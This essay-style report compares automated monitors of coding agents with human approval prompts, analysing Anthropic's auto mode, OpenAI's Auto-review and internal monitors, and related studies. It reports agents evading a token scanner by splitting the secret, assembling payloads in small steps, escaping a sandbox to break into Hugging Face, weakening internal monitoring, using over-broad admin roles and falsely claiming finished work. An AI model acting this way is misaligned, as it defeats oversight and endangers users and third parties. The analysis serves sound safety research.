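Correct blocks outnumber mistaken ones only when more than about 48 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. If the working agent became safer, its monitor would therefore look worse even though the monitor had not changed, because a smaller share of its blocks would be correct.

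The middle row shows why Anthropic accepted the extra misses. With the fast filter alone, the system would stop 849 harmless actions to catch nine dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage misses about one of those nine but removes more than 800 mistaken stops. If each stop interrupted the engineer, 849 would bring back the approval fatigue that auto mode was meant to end, and even 40 would mean about five unnecessary questions for every useful one. But a blocked agent usually finds another way, so a mistaken block typically leads to just one retry, and the system can work well even if most of its blocks are mistaken.

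The number of blocks is therefore also poor evidence of how much good a monitor does. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, the payroll company, contained at least one block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session that sends it 26 harmless actions and no dangerous ones has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.996^26) of containing at least one block.

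Individual cases are better evidence that auto mode can prevent serious harm, though they don't show how often it does. In one long session inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent asked to arrange read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full administrative control.

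### Auto-review: a judge at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox to determine which actions need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that, by default, Codex may read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands, but cannot access the internet. It must ask permission to go beyond these limits, and the user ordinarily approves or refuses the request. Under Auto-review, the limits stay the same, but a second Codex agent decides instead of the user.

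Trębacz and colleagues favour a separate reviewing agent because developers optimise the working agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a request for approval as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only decides whether one action may cross the boundary. At the time of publication, it ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, although more powerful models were better at recognising risks and the user's intent in OpenAI's tests.

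A sandbox is a firm barrier against harm to anything outside it, but it doesn't protect valuable things inside. Deleting a branch on a shared server requires the network, so Codex would have to ask for permission, and the reviewing agent would judge the request. Deleting an unsaved draft from the project folder requires nothing outside the sandbox, so no one would review it. Auto mode would send that deletion command to its classifier.

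The reviewing agent also reads more of the session than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent receives a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the working agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their output, and the exact request. It does not receive the working agent's hidden chain of thought. It can look things up as long as it changes nothing, but it rarely does.

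If the reviewing agent refuses an action, Codex gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask. The user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The request then goes back to the reviewing agent with the user's approval attached, and the agent can still refuse if the organisation's policy does not let users override that kind of block.

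Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. Users therefore had to consider 3 requests instead of 720. The counts don't show whether the seven refusals were justified or whether any of the 713 approvals was a mistake.

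To measure how often the reviewing agent refuses requests unnecessarily, OpenAI gave it requests that OpenAI staff had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. People who approve by reflex let some bad requests through, so some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, and the figure is not a false-alarm rate.

Real sessions contain too few dangerous actions to measure misses, so OpenAI used synthetic ones. The reviewing agent's recall, the share of dangerous actions it caught, was 90.3% on the overeager cases, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It therefore missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. But auto mode's figure comes from 52 real actions, too few to rule out a true rate of 9.7%, and each company wrote or chose its own cases. The two figures therefore give no good reason to prefer either system.

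The result for prompt injection also depends on the choice of cases. Recall was 99.3% for attacks that ran outside code, stole secrets or uploaded data. It fell to 90.2% when OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewing agent mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that their own researchers often agreed. If they are right, some of the cases did not belong in a test of dangerous actions, and the 90.2% is hard to interpret.

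They also report 96.1% recall on the hard part of MonitoringBench, where the reviewing agent succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in the sequence. This is a generous standard for a gate, because the agent can succeed by refusing an action that comes after the damage is done.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", since human and automated testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They do not expect any system of this kind to offer firm guarantees. They also do not present it as a defence against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims from its overseers. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewing agent does not check actions. For those risks they recommend additional methods, including monitoring of the chain of thought.

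### OpenAI's internal monitor: the whole record

OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring on the coding agents that its own staff run. The company described the system in March 2026, and Tarre (2026) reported on it in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session in full within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's chain of thought and the output of every command. It then assigned the session a category and a severity level, and passed suspicious sessions to people in OpenAI's safety and security teams. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the gaps mainly in unusual or local set-ups.

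In five months the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI's testers were provoking bad behaviour. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a team can investigate properly. Because people review its alerts, this monitor needs a lower false alarm rate than auto mode. If it covered 20 million sessions, for instance, false alarms on 0.4% of them would come to 80,000, or more than 500 a day.

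In one session the monitor caught, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong, then settled on an approach that respected the limits. The full record was valuable here because a gate that judged each step separately could have passed them all. OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to its own instructions to the agent. Rewriting them made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

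OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses on real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every session that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. But employees report what they notice, so this is mostly evidence about conspicuous cases. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI considered that test easier than real use in several ways.

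### From reviewing the record to stopping the run

OpenAI soon had reason to want faster intervention. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that could work for very long periods and kept trying where earlier models had given up. When a scanner blocked it for using an access token, the model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran. It stated, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

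OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows each session as it runs. The monitor looks across the whole session for signs that the agent is getting around a constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity, but that is debatable for at least one of them. In that case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was permitted to kill on its part of the cluster, and the command did no harm only because it timed out.

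Coverage was also a problem. That summer, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had concentrated on internal use and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The near-complete coverage reported in March applied only to coding agents in ordinary internal use.

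The expanded system begins with activation probes, small detectors that look for patterns in a model's internal activity rather than its words. Like auto mode's fast filter, they use little compute, are deliberately oversensitive, and pass suspicious activity to slower, more capable models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes three further layers of automated review and a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains that a reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, checks what the task was meant to test, and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence.

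OpenAI sends internal Codex sessions and the most advanced training runs straight to the reviewing model, without using the probes. The model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

OpenAI estimated in August that all this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

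According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, they did not break into Hugging Face until more than 30 hours after that point. This is encouraging, but OpenAI knew about the incident when it built the system. An incident in September was a better test. A model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet, and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Eighteen minutes is quick enough to interrupt an intrusion that takes a day, but too slow to stop a command that deletes a server's branches in seconds.

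A monitor also has to keep running. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

In the expanded system, OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes have cleared, which offers a partial way to estimate what the monitors miss. If the reviewing model found 10 serious cases in that sample, the probes would have missed roughly 200 in all. But the sample can reveal only cases that the reviewing model recognises, so the estimate will be too low if that model tends to overlook the same behaviour as the probes. The sample also excludes internal Codex sessions, which never pass through the probes. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Those tests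 can uncover misses that the sample would not, provided that their designers think of the right attacks.

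## What happens when both judge the same actions?

We can tell whether a monitor does better than the person it replaces only if both judge the same actions. Anthropic published such a comparison in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether each tester approved the command, and auto mode judged the same commands.

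The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
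| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue probably explains the testers' decline, but it accounts for little of the gap between them and auto mode. Even if every session had been short, testers would have blocked far less than auto mode's 89%.

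The decline may also overstate the effect of fatigue. Each tester encountered only one planted command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the decline reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

### How much the second judge adds

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode before a command could run would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), six more than auto mode alone (89.0%). To block those six, every tester would have had to keep answering every prompt.

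The general rule is:

share missed by both = monitor's miss rate × share of the monitor's misses that the person also misses

In the experiment, auto mode missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 94.8% of those, so 10.4% got past both. The person's contribution depends on how well they do on the commands that get past the monitor, and here the testers did worse than usual. They caught 6 of auto mode's 116 misses, about 5%. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. If the 1,053 trials were independent, chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than once in a hundred experiments. A likely reason is that some commands looked less dangerous than others to both judges, so their errors were correlated.

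But the correlation made little difference to the result. Even if the testers had caught 16 of the misses, the combined rate would have been only 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they caught little overall. A more attentive reviewer who caught 60% of auto mode's misses would have raised the combined rate to nearly 96%. The experiment is good evidence that an inattentive reviewer adds almost nothing to this monitor, but it doesn't show that a careful one would be redundant. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers rely on). That advice makes sense if people read a rare and important request more carefully than the testers did.

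The result also depends on who makes the final decision. If the testers could have overruled auto mode's blocks, and had made the same decisions as in the experiment, only the 137 commands that both blocked (13.0%) would have been stopped, slightly fewer than the testers blocked on their own. A warning from the monitor would probably make some people check more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

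### Objections to the experiment

Anthropic's result probably understates how well a careful owner would do, because the testers did not own the code and a dangerous command could not damage anything they cared about. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners vary their scrutiny with the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences of the action. An engineer whose colleagues' branches are at risk has more reason to read a prompt than a tester in a temporary environment.

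But owners are not always careful. The survey by Wu and colleagues found this even among developers who reviewed their agents' code closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Caring about the project does not seem to be enough to make people read every prompt, though the survey cannot show how many dangerous commands these developers would miss.

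The testers' skill is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as "paid professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog. Someone who can't tell what a command does may approve it even when well rested.

The planted commands were also blatant, which favors the monitor. People's main advantage over it is that they know what they had wanted, and these commands gave them no chance to use that knowledge.

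Anthropic does not report how many different commands it planted. If the vendor reused a small set, the 1,053 trials would be a much weaker test of auto mode than they appear, because a monitor tends to give the same answer to the same command. For example, if 27 commands were each shown to 39 testers and the monitor missed 3 of those commands every time, its miss rate would still be 11%. The overlap between the two judges' errors might then be due to a few unusual commands.

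The published results also omit false-alarm rates, and a high catch rate means little without them. Auto mode's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in March, which suggests that it did not get its high score by blocking indiscriminately, but that test used an earlier version and different actions. The missing rate matters even more for the testers, who blocked 13.6% of the dangerous prompts. If they refused only 3% of the harmless ones, which is how often Claude Code users refuse prompts overall, then some of them noticed the danger. But they were barely distinguishing dangerous prompts from harmless ones if they refused about 13% of both.

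Anthropic commissioned the study, sells the product and used the result to justify making it the default. Anthropic says auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. But its announcement gives results for people on only two measures, this experiment and a comparison of real sessions. The attacks by Apollo Research and a separate outside evaluation of prompt injection tested the monitor but not human reviewers.

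These objections weaken some conclusions more than others. The testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match auto mode, so it is credible that people who click through prompts miss far more blatant dangers than this monitor does. The exact size of the gap is much less certain, and so is the claim that a person adds almost nothing when she has a stake in the outcome.

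### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison uses sessions of real work from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts they came from had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

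Serious harm (level 7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

This comparison is less artificial than the experiment, since the users had their own work to protect. But it includes only sessions that the safety systems flagged, so the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 24 in each mode contained serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally harmful. The systems might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, blocked commands left a suspicious record. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so readers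 can't check this or calculate the uncertainty.

The users also chose their own mode, so those who had switched auto mode on may have differed from the rest in skill, caution or the kind of work they did. Some bias could make auto mode look worse than it is, because Anthropic says it lets tasks run for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more opportunities for harm.

A person also may not have read the harmful command in manual mode, because broad standing permissions let many commands run without a prompt. Anthropic does not say whether it excluded such cases. If it didn't, the figures compare two ways of using the product more than they compare human judgement with a monitor's. The grader is also a model, and it may overlook some of the same harms as the model inside auto mode, which would make auto mode look safer.

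OpenAI makes a looser comparison, saying that its internal monitor flagged every session employees had reported. In a table like the one above, the count of cases that only a person caught would be zero, but we wouldn't know how many cases both missed. Employees were not reviewing every session, so matching their reports is an easy test for a monitor that reads the whole record. The monitor also flagged sessions that employees hadn't reported, which is some evidence that it finds things people don't report.

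### Tests by outsiders

The day after the announcement, Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agreed with Anthropic's main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would not keep them safe. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The independent tests so far are less favourable to auto mode, though none repeats the experiment with the testers.

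*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test. It used four tasks, including cleaning up branches, each written in 32 versions. The versions differed in how clearly the user identified the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Opus, with human verification, then judged whether each of the agent's 253 actions stayed within what the user had authorised.

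| | Blocked | Allowed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 | 81.0% missed |
| 111 authorised actions | 22 | 89 | 19.8% false alarms |

Many of the missed actions never reached the classifier. When the agent lacked the command-line tool it expected, it often edited project files to get the same effect, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it judged. It was more likely to miss an action on a single object than one on a large group, which suggests it relied partly on how broad the action looked.

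This 81% does not contradict the 11% in Anthropic's experiment. Ji and colleagues tested an early version of auto mode on cases near the boundary of the user's permission, whereas Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands. But the contrast shows how much a miss rate depends on the actions in the test. Nobody measured how well people would do on these ambiguous requests. The engineer who typed one would know what she meant, so a person may well add more here than in Anthropic's experiment.

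Both judges can miss a danger when the command looks exactly like what the user asked for. In one test, the user asks the agent to run a database migration, a routine update to the database's structure, with the command "make migrate". The agent proposes that command, but the project's own files make it delete three tables as well. An engineer who saw only the command would have no more reason to block it than auto mode did. The test comes from *Shall We Approve?* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that surveyed developers. In the paper's 102 tasks where a tool does hidden damage, harm occurred in 62.7% under auto mode and in 71.6% without any approval step, though the second figure comes from a somewhat different set-up.

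The team then replaced auto mode's classifier with its own system, Caper, which first runs each command in a sandbox and shows a model what changed. Harm fell to 6.9% with the same working agent and the same model as judge. This suggests that information about a command's effects can matter more than who judges it, at least for hidden damage. But the team had an interest in Caper's success. It also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results do not measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

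*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about people of any independent study. Participants had no professional software background. Each saw the same 18 everyday actions, such as emails and purchases, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, compared with about 54% in the group with automated review. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked the least. The difference between separate approval and automated review is too small to establish which design was better. Yan also compares whole designs, so the study does not isolate the difference between a person's judgement and a model's.

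Even so, 60% is far above the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers managed. Several features of Yan's study would have made reviewing much easier than it is during a day with a coding agent. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants often had reason to say no. The prompts described actions in plain language, and participants had practised on examples of each kind of consequence. There were also 18 prompts rather than 50, which left less time for fatigue. The result is still a strong reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on human review.

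### Evidence from code review

Software projects offer a longer record of people and AI systems judging the same work. Developers usually change shared code by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the project. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects between May 2022 and February 2026.

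They divided each project's history into three periods. The first was before any generative AI took part in reviews, the second began when a language model first commented on a change, and the third began when the project first used an AI agent that could look up context and run tools. They measured speed as the number of days from submission to decision per thousand lines changed. They measured quality by counting "review smells", six warning signs in the review process such as very large changes, missing context or a wait of more than two days.

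| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Pull requests with an AI agent reviewer, last period | Days per thousand lines, first → last period | Pull requests with a warning sign, first → last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 → 6.0 | 83.8% → 85.8% |
| Heavy use of language models from early on | 22% | 93% | 5.4 → 5.3 | 83.6% → 88.0% |
| Rapid move to agents | 32% | 76% | 10.4 → 5.9 | 81.0% → 83.5% |

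Reviews became significantly faster in the projects that adopted AI gradually and in those that moved rapidly to agents, but not in those that had used language models heavily from early on. The share of pull requests with a warning sign rose significantly only in this last group. Quality did not clearly improve in any group.

The gain in speed may partly reflect how it was measured, in days per thousand lines. A large change can score well on this measure even if its review is slow, and in the two groups that sped up, agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. But the share of reviews that lasted more than two days, which does not depend on size, also fell. Some of the gain is therefore probably real, although the study can't show that the AI reviewers caused it.

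The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Most of the difference between human-only reviews and reviews with AI came from one warning sign, "review buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and, on average, in 53% of those with agents. But a project that runs one AI reviewer on every change will trigger this warning automatically. Relying on a single reviewer could still be a problem, because any blind spot would affect every change. Zhong and colleagues did not count the bugs that reviewers missed, so their results don't show whether the code became better or worse.

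In the study's reviews that agents started, and in those that involved several agents, the agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases. They posted a summary of the change, and the human reviewer replied with a single short comment. After an agent summarized a bug fix, one reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change. Both the agent and the person had reviewed the fix, but the person had apparently not seen the bug and so was unlikely to notice if the agent's summary was wrong.

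## Which of them understands the situation, and which is consistent?

The reviewer who approved a bug fix without being able to reproduce the bug had read the change but lacked a fact about it. People who say that a human reviewer has "context" and a monitor doesn't usually lump together several kinds of knowledge, and either can have one kind without the others. Four kinds matter for most agent actions: what the user meant, what was authorised, what the action would affect, and what the organisation expects but hasn't written down.

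### Four kinds of context

The engineer who asks for a clean-up of old branches knows best what she meant. A monitor has only her words, but they are very useful. Anthropic tried a version of auto mode's classifier that received the agent's commands but not the user's messages. It missed fewer overeager actions than the version Anthropic chose, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. A colleague who reviews the command also has only her words, unless he asks her what she meant. Even the engineer may not have had a complete intention. If she never thought about remote branches until a prompt mentioned them, her answer is a new decision.

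Authorisation differs from meaning because people can want things they have no right to permit. The engineer may want her colleague's branch gone, but it isn't hers to delete. Where permission is on record, a monitor may be able to read it as well as a person can. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 50 scenarios that keep the operation fixed and change only the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, is acceptable while a delegation is active but not after someone has revoked it. Each scenario has two versions that permit the operation and two that forbid it, so a monitor that blocks everything is wrong half the time. Two of the eight monitoring set-ups judged all 160 test cases correctly. A model built to screen for harmful content, included as a control, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

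Real sessions seldom contain such clear evidence. Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on requests whose limits were deliberately unclear. The published rates imply that the classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unauthorised actions it judged (30%) and 22 of the 69 authorised ones (32%), so a block on these requests did not indicate that the user hadn't authorised the action. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that missing evidence is a bigger obstacle than reasoning about permission.

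Neither judge can reliably tell from a command what it would affect. Wu and colleagues, who built the approval system Caper, tested this with pairs of tasks in which the request and the command were identical, but the command ran a destructive tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. When the judging model read the whole conversation but had no information about the command's effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. With a report of what the command had done in a sandbox, those figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Caper's sandbox has no network access, though, so a trial run of the branch deletion would show an attempt to contact the server but not whose branches would disappear.

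People who have been on a team for a while have an advantage when its norms are unwritten. For example, a team may keep a two-year-old branch because one customer still runs that version, but nobody has told the newest hire or included this in the monitor's instructions. The team can write the rule down, but simple permission settings often can't enforce it. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers put in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. An AI classifier estimated that the product's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and labels from human annotators suggested that the true share was well below that. A permission setting can block a command or a folder, but it can't recognise a secret inside a file. A monitor that reads the instructions might be able to, which is a reason to use one for written norms, but the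 team still depends on its members for norms that nobody has written down.

### "Clean up the PR"

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent. In one example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request). She could want a clearer description, leftover debugging code removed, or a dozen small commits (saved sets of changes) combined into one.

Suppose the agent tidies the history by combining the commits on her machine. The server rejects an ordinary upload because its copy of the branch no longer matches, so the agent proposes a force-push, which would overwrite the server's copy. If a colleague has added a commit that the agent never downloaded, the force-push would remove that commit from the branch.

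The classifier identifies a force-push as an action that can destroy work. It then finds the user's request to clean up this pull request and mistakenly accepts it as consent, without checking whether her words cover replacing a history that other people share. An earlier approval can cause the same error. If she allowed one force-push in the morning, the classifier may count that as permission for another in the afternoon, when the branch contains someone else's work.

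A stricter reading of consent would prevent this but would also block much of what users want, because people rarely name every step of a job. Someone who asks an agent to publish a new version expects it to run several commands they haven't mentioned. Anthropic reported in March that it had tried rewording the classifier's instructions and had not found a fix that did more good than harm. Its current rules require the user to name the branch before a force-push, which deals with this case but presumably causes some unnecessary blocks.

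The engineer knows better than the classifier whether she wanted the history rewritten, but she may not know about her colleague's commit. Software can look that up, so the prompt could show her that the force-push would remove one commit and name the colleague who wrote it. Only she, or perhaps the colleague, can judge whether removing it is acceptable.

### Supplying what is missing

Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode provide some evidence that such facts help. After the first round, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, including whether a repository (a project's stored code and history) was public or private, the state of the project's version control, and rules about where different kinds of data may go. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about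 2% of those the old one had caught. At those rates, 12 misses in 100 would fall to about 8, close to the overall figure of 7%.

The new facts are a plausible cause of the gain, but Anthropic changed the rules and the facts together and did not report what each contributed. It also gave no false-alarm rate for the test, so some of the gain could have come from a stricter classifier. The attacks were synthetic, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use.

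Most earlier AI code reviewers read only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines, according to OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI found that a reviewer built on GPT-5 caught many serious problems that way but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, improving both recall and precision (the share of its comments that were correct). Training the model specifically for code review helped further.

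A diff may change what a function returns without showing the other code that relies on the old value. A reviewer with the whole repository can find that code, and one that can run it can check whether anything breaks. OpenAI's published comparison doesn't separate these two advantages. It also concerns bugs rather than what the engineer intended, and a complete copy of the code would not show whether she had meant to include her remote branches.

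Giving a monitor more material doesn't always improve its decisions. Auto mode's classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's own messages and the output of its commands. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. In the Caper tests without information about effects, moving from the command alone to the full conversation cut harm from 44.1% to 17.6% but raised mistaken blocks from 52.0% to 61.8%. When the monitor saw only the command and the report of effects, harm was 1.0% and there were no mistaken blocks. This suggests that designers should look for the fact that separates a harmless action from a dangerous one before they give a monitor more of the conversation.

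### How much do reviewers know about the work?

The same test applies to people. An engineer who writes her own code learns how it fits together, but she may learn much less when an agent writes it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who completed a web development task with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. Those with the agent preferred it and did better on the initial task, but they understood their code less well.

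In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written, and 58% said the same of tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which developers had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review". The engineer in this position still knows what she asked for, but she knows less than she did about what the agent's next command would affect.

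A summary may not restore it. In the same survey, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. Someone who reads only the agent's account has no independent way to notice this. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that some developers skim the agent's conversation to spot where it goes off course. One developer had to make sure the agent did not invent or change the criteria for its own work. Skimming might catch a change of direction but is a poor way to catch a single word in a command.

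Supervising several agents divides the reviewer's knowledge further. She may approve a database change for one project while still thinking about another. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel, then built a control panel and tested it with 16 participants. They reported that they were more aware of what was going on and could comfortably supervise more sessions, but the panel did not by itself make the agents' work easier to verify. A display that lets one person run six agents instead of three could therefore leave her knowing less about each.

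The claim that "the human has the context" is thus fair if it means that the person who makes a request knows, at about the time she makes it, what she wants. But a monitor with access to the repository and the results of a trial run may have more information than she does about what a command would affect.

### How stable is a monitor's verdict?

A monitor applies the same instructions to the thousandth action as to the first, but a small edit to those instructions can change its verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave AI judges records of agents' behaviour and a written safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Three annotators checked that each type of rewrite was equivalent. Because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt, they first measured how often that happened and subtracted that rate.

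For the four small models they tested, equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond this background noise. For three of the four, the most disruptive change was moving an exception from the middle of the policy to a section at the front. The team also tried rewrites that slightly changed the policy's force or framing. Across both kinds of rewrite, between 18% and 43% of reversals were clear cases of an equivalent rewrite changing the verdict. For a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent rewrites caused no reversals beyond the noise, though 31% of all its reversals were of this unjustified kind. Using stronger models may largely solve the wording problem, but companies often choose small ones for monitoring because monitors must be fast and cheap.

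Consistency also seems to depend on the form of the question. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 AI judges the same questions in two wordings, again allowing for noise. Rewording lowered agreement by 18 percentage points when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, but by only 3 to 6 points when they chose between two texts or said whether a statement was true. None of these tasks involved an agent's actions, but the results suggest that a verdict of "allow" or "block" will be steadier than a severity score, such as the 0–10 grades Anthropic used to compare real sessions. The scale explains only part of the difference, however, since coherence was still the least stable task when the team reduced its scores to two categories.

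An AI judge's average score can stay stable while its individual verdicts change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an identical rerun of an AI judge changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts but moved the overall score by only about one point. The judge was comparing answers from two closely matched models, so near-ties were probably common, and the rate for safety decisions could be much lower. But a monitor that approves or blocks actions relies on single verdicts, and an agent can retry a blocked action. Suppose a monitor blocks a dangerous command nine times in ten, and the agent may attempt it three times before the system calls a person. If the verdicts were independent, the chance that the command gets through would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

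Software settings can matter as much as wording. Jing and colleagues asked one small model for a decision and its reasons in a fixed format. The model carried out only 10 of 80 permitted operations, mostly because the software couldn't parse its answers and blocked by default. When they kept the same prompt but forced the output into the right format, it completed 71. It let through no forbidden operation in either run, so the two settings would have scored the same on harm prevented.

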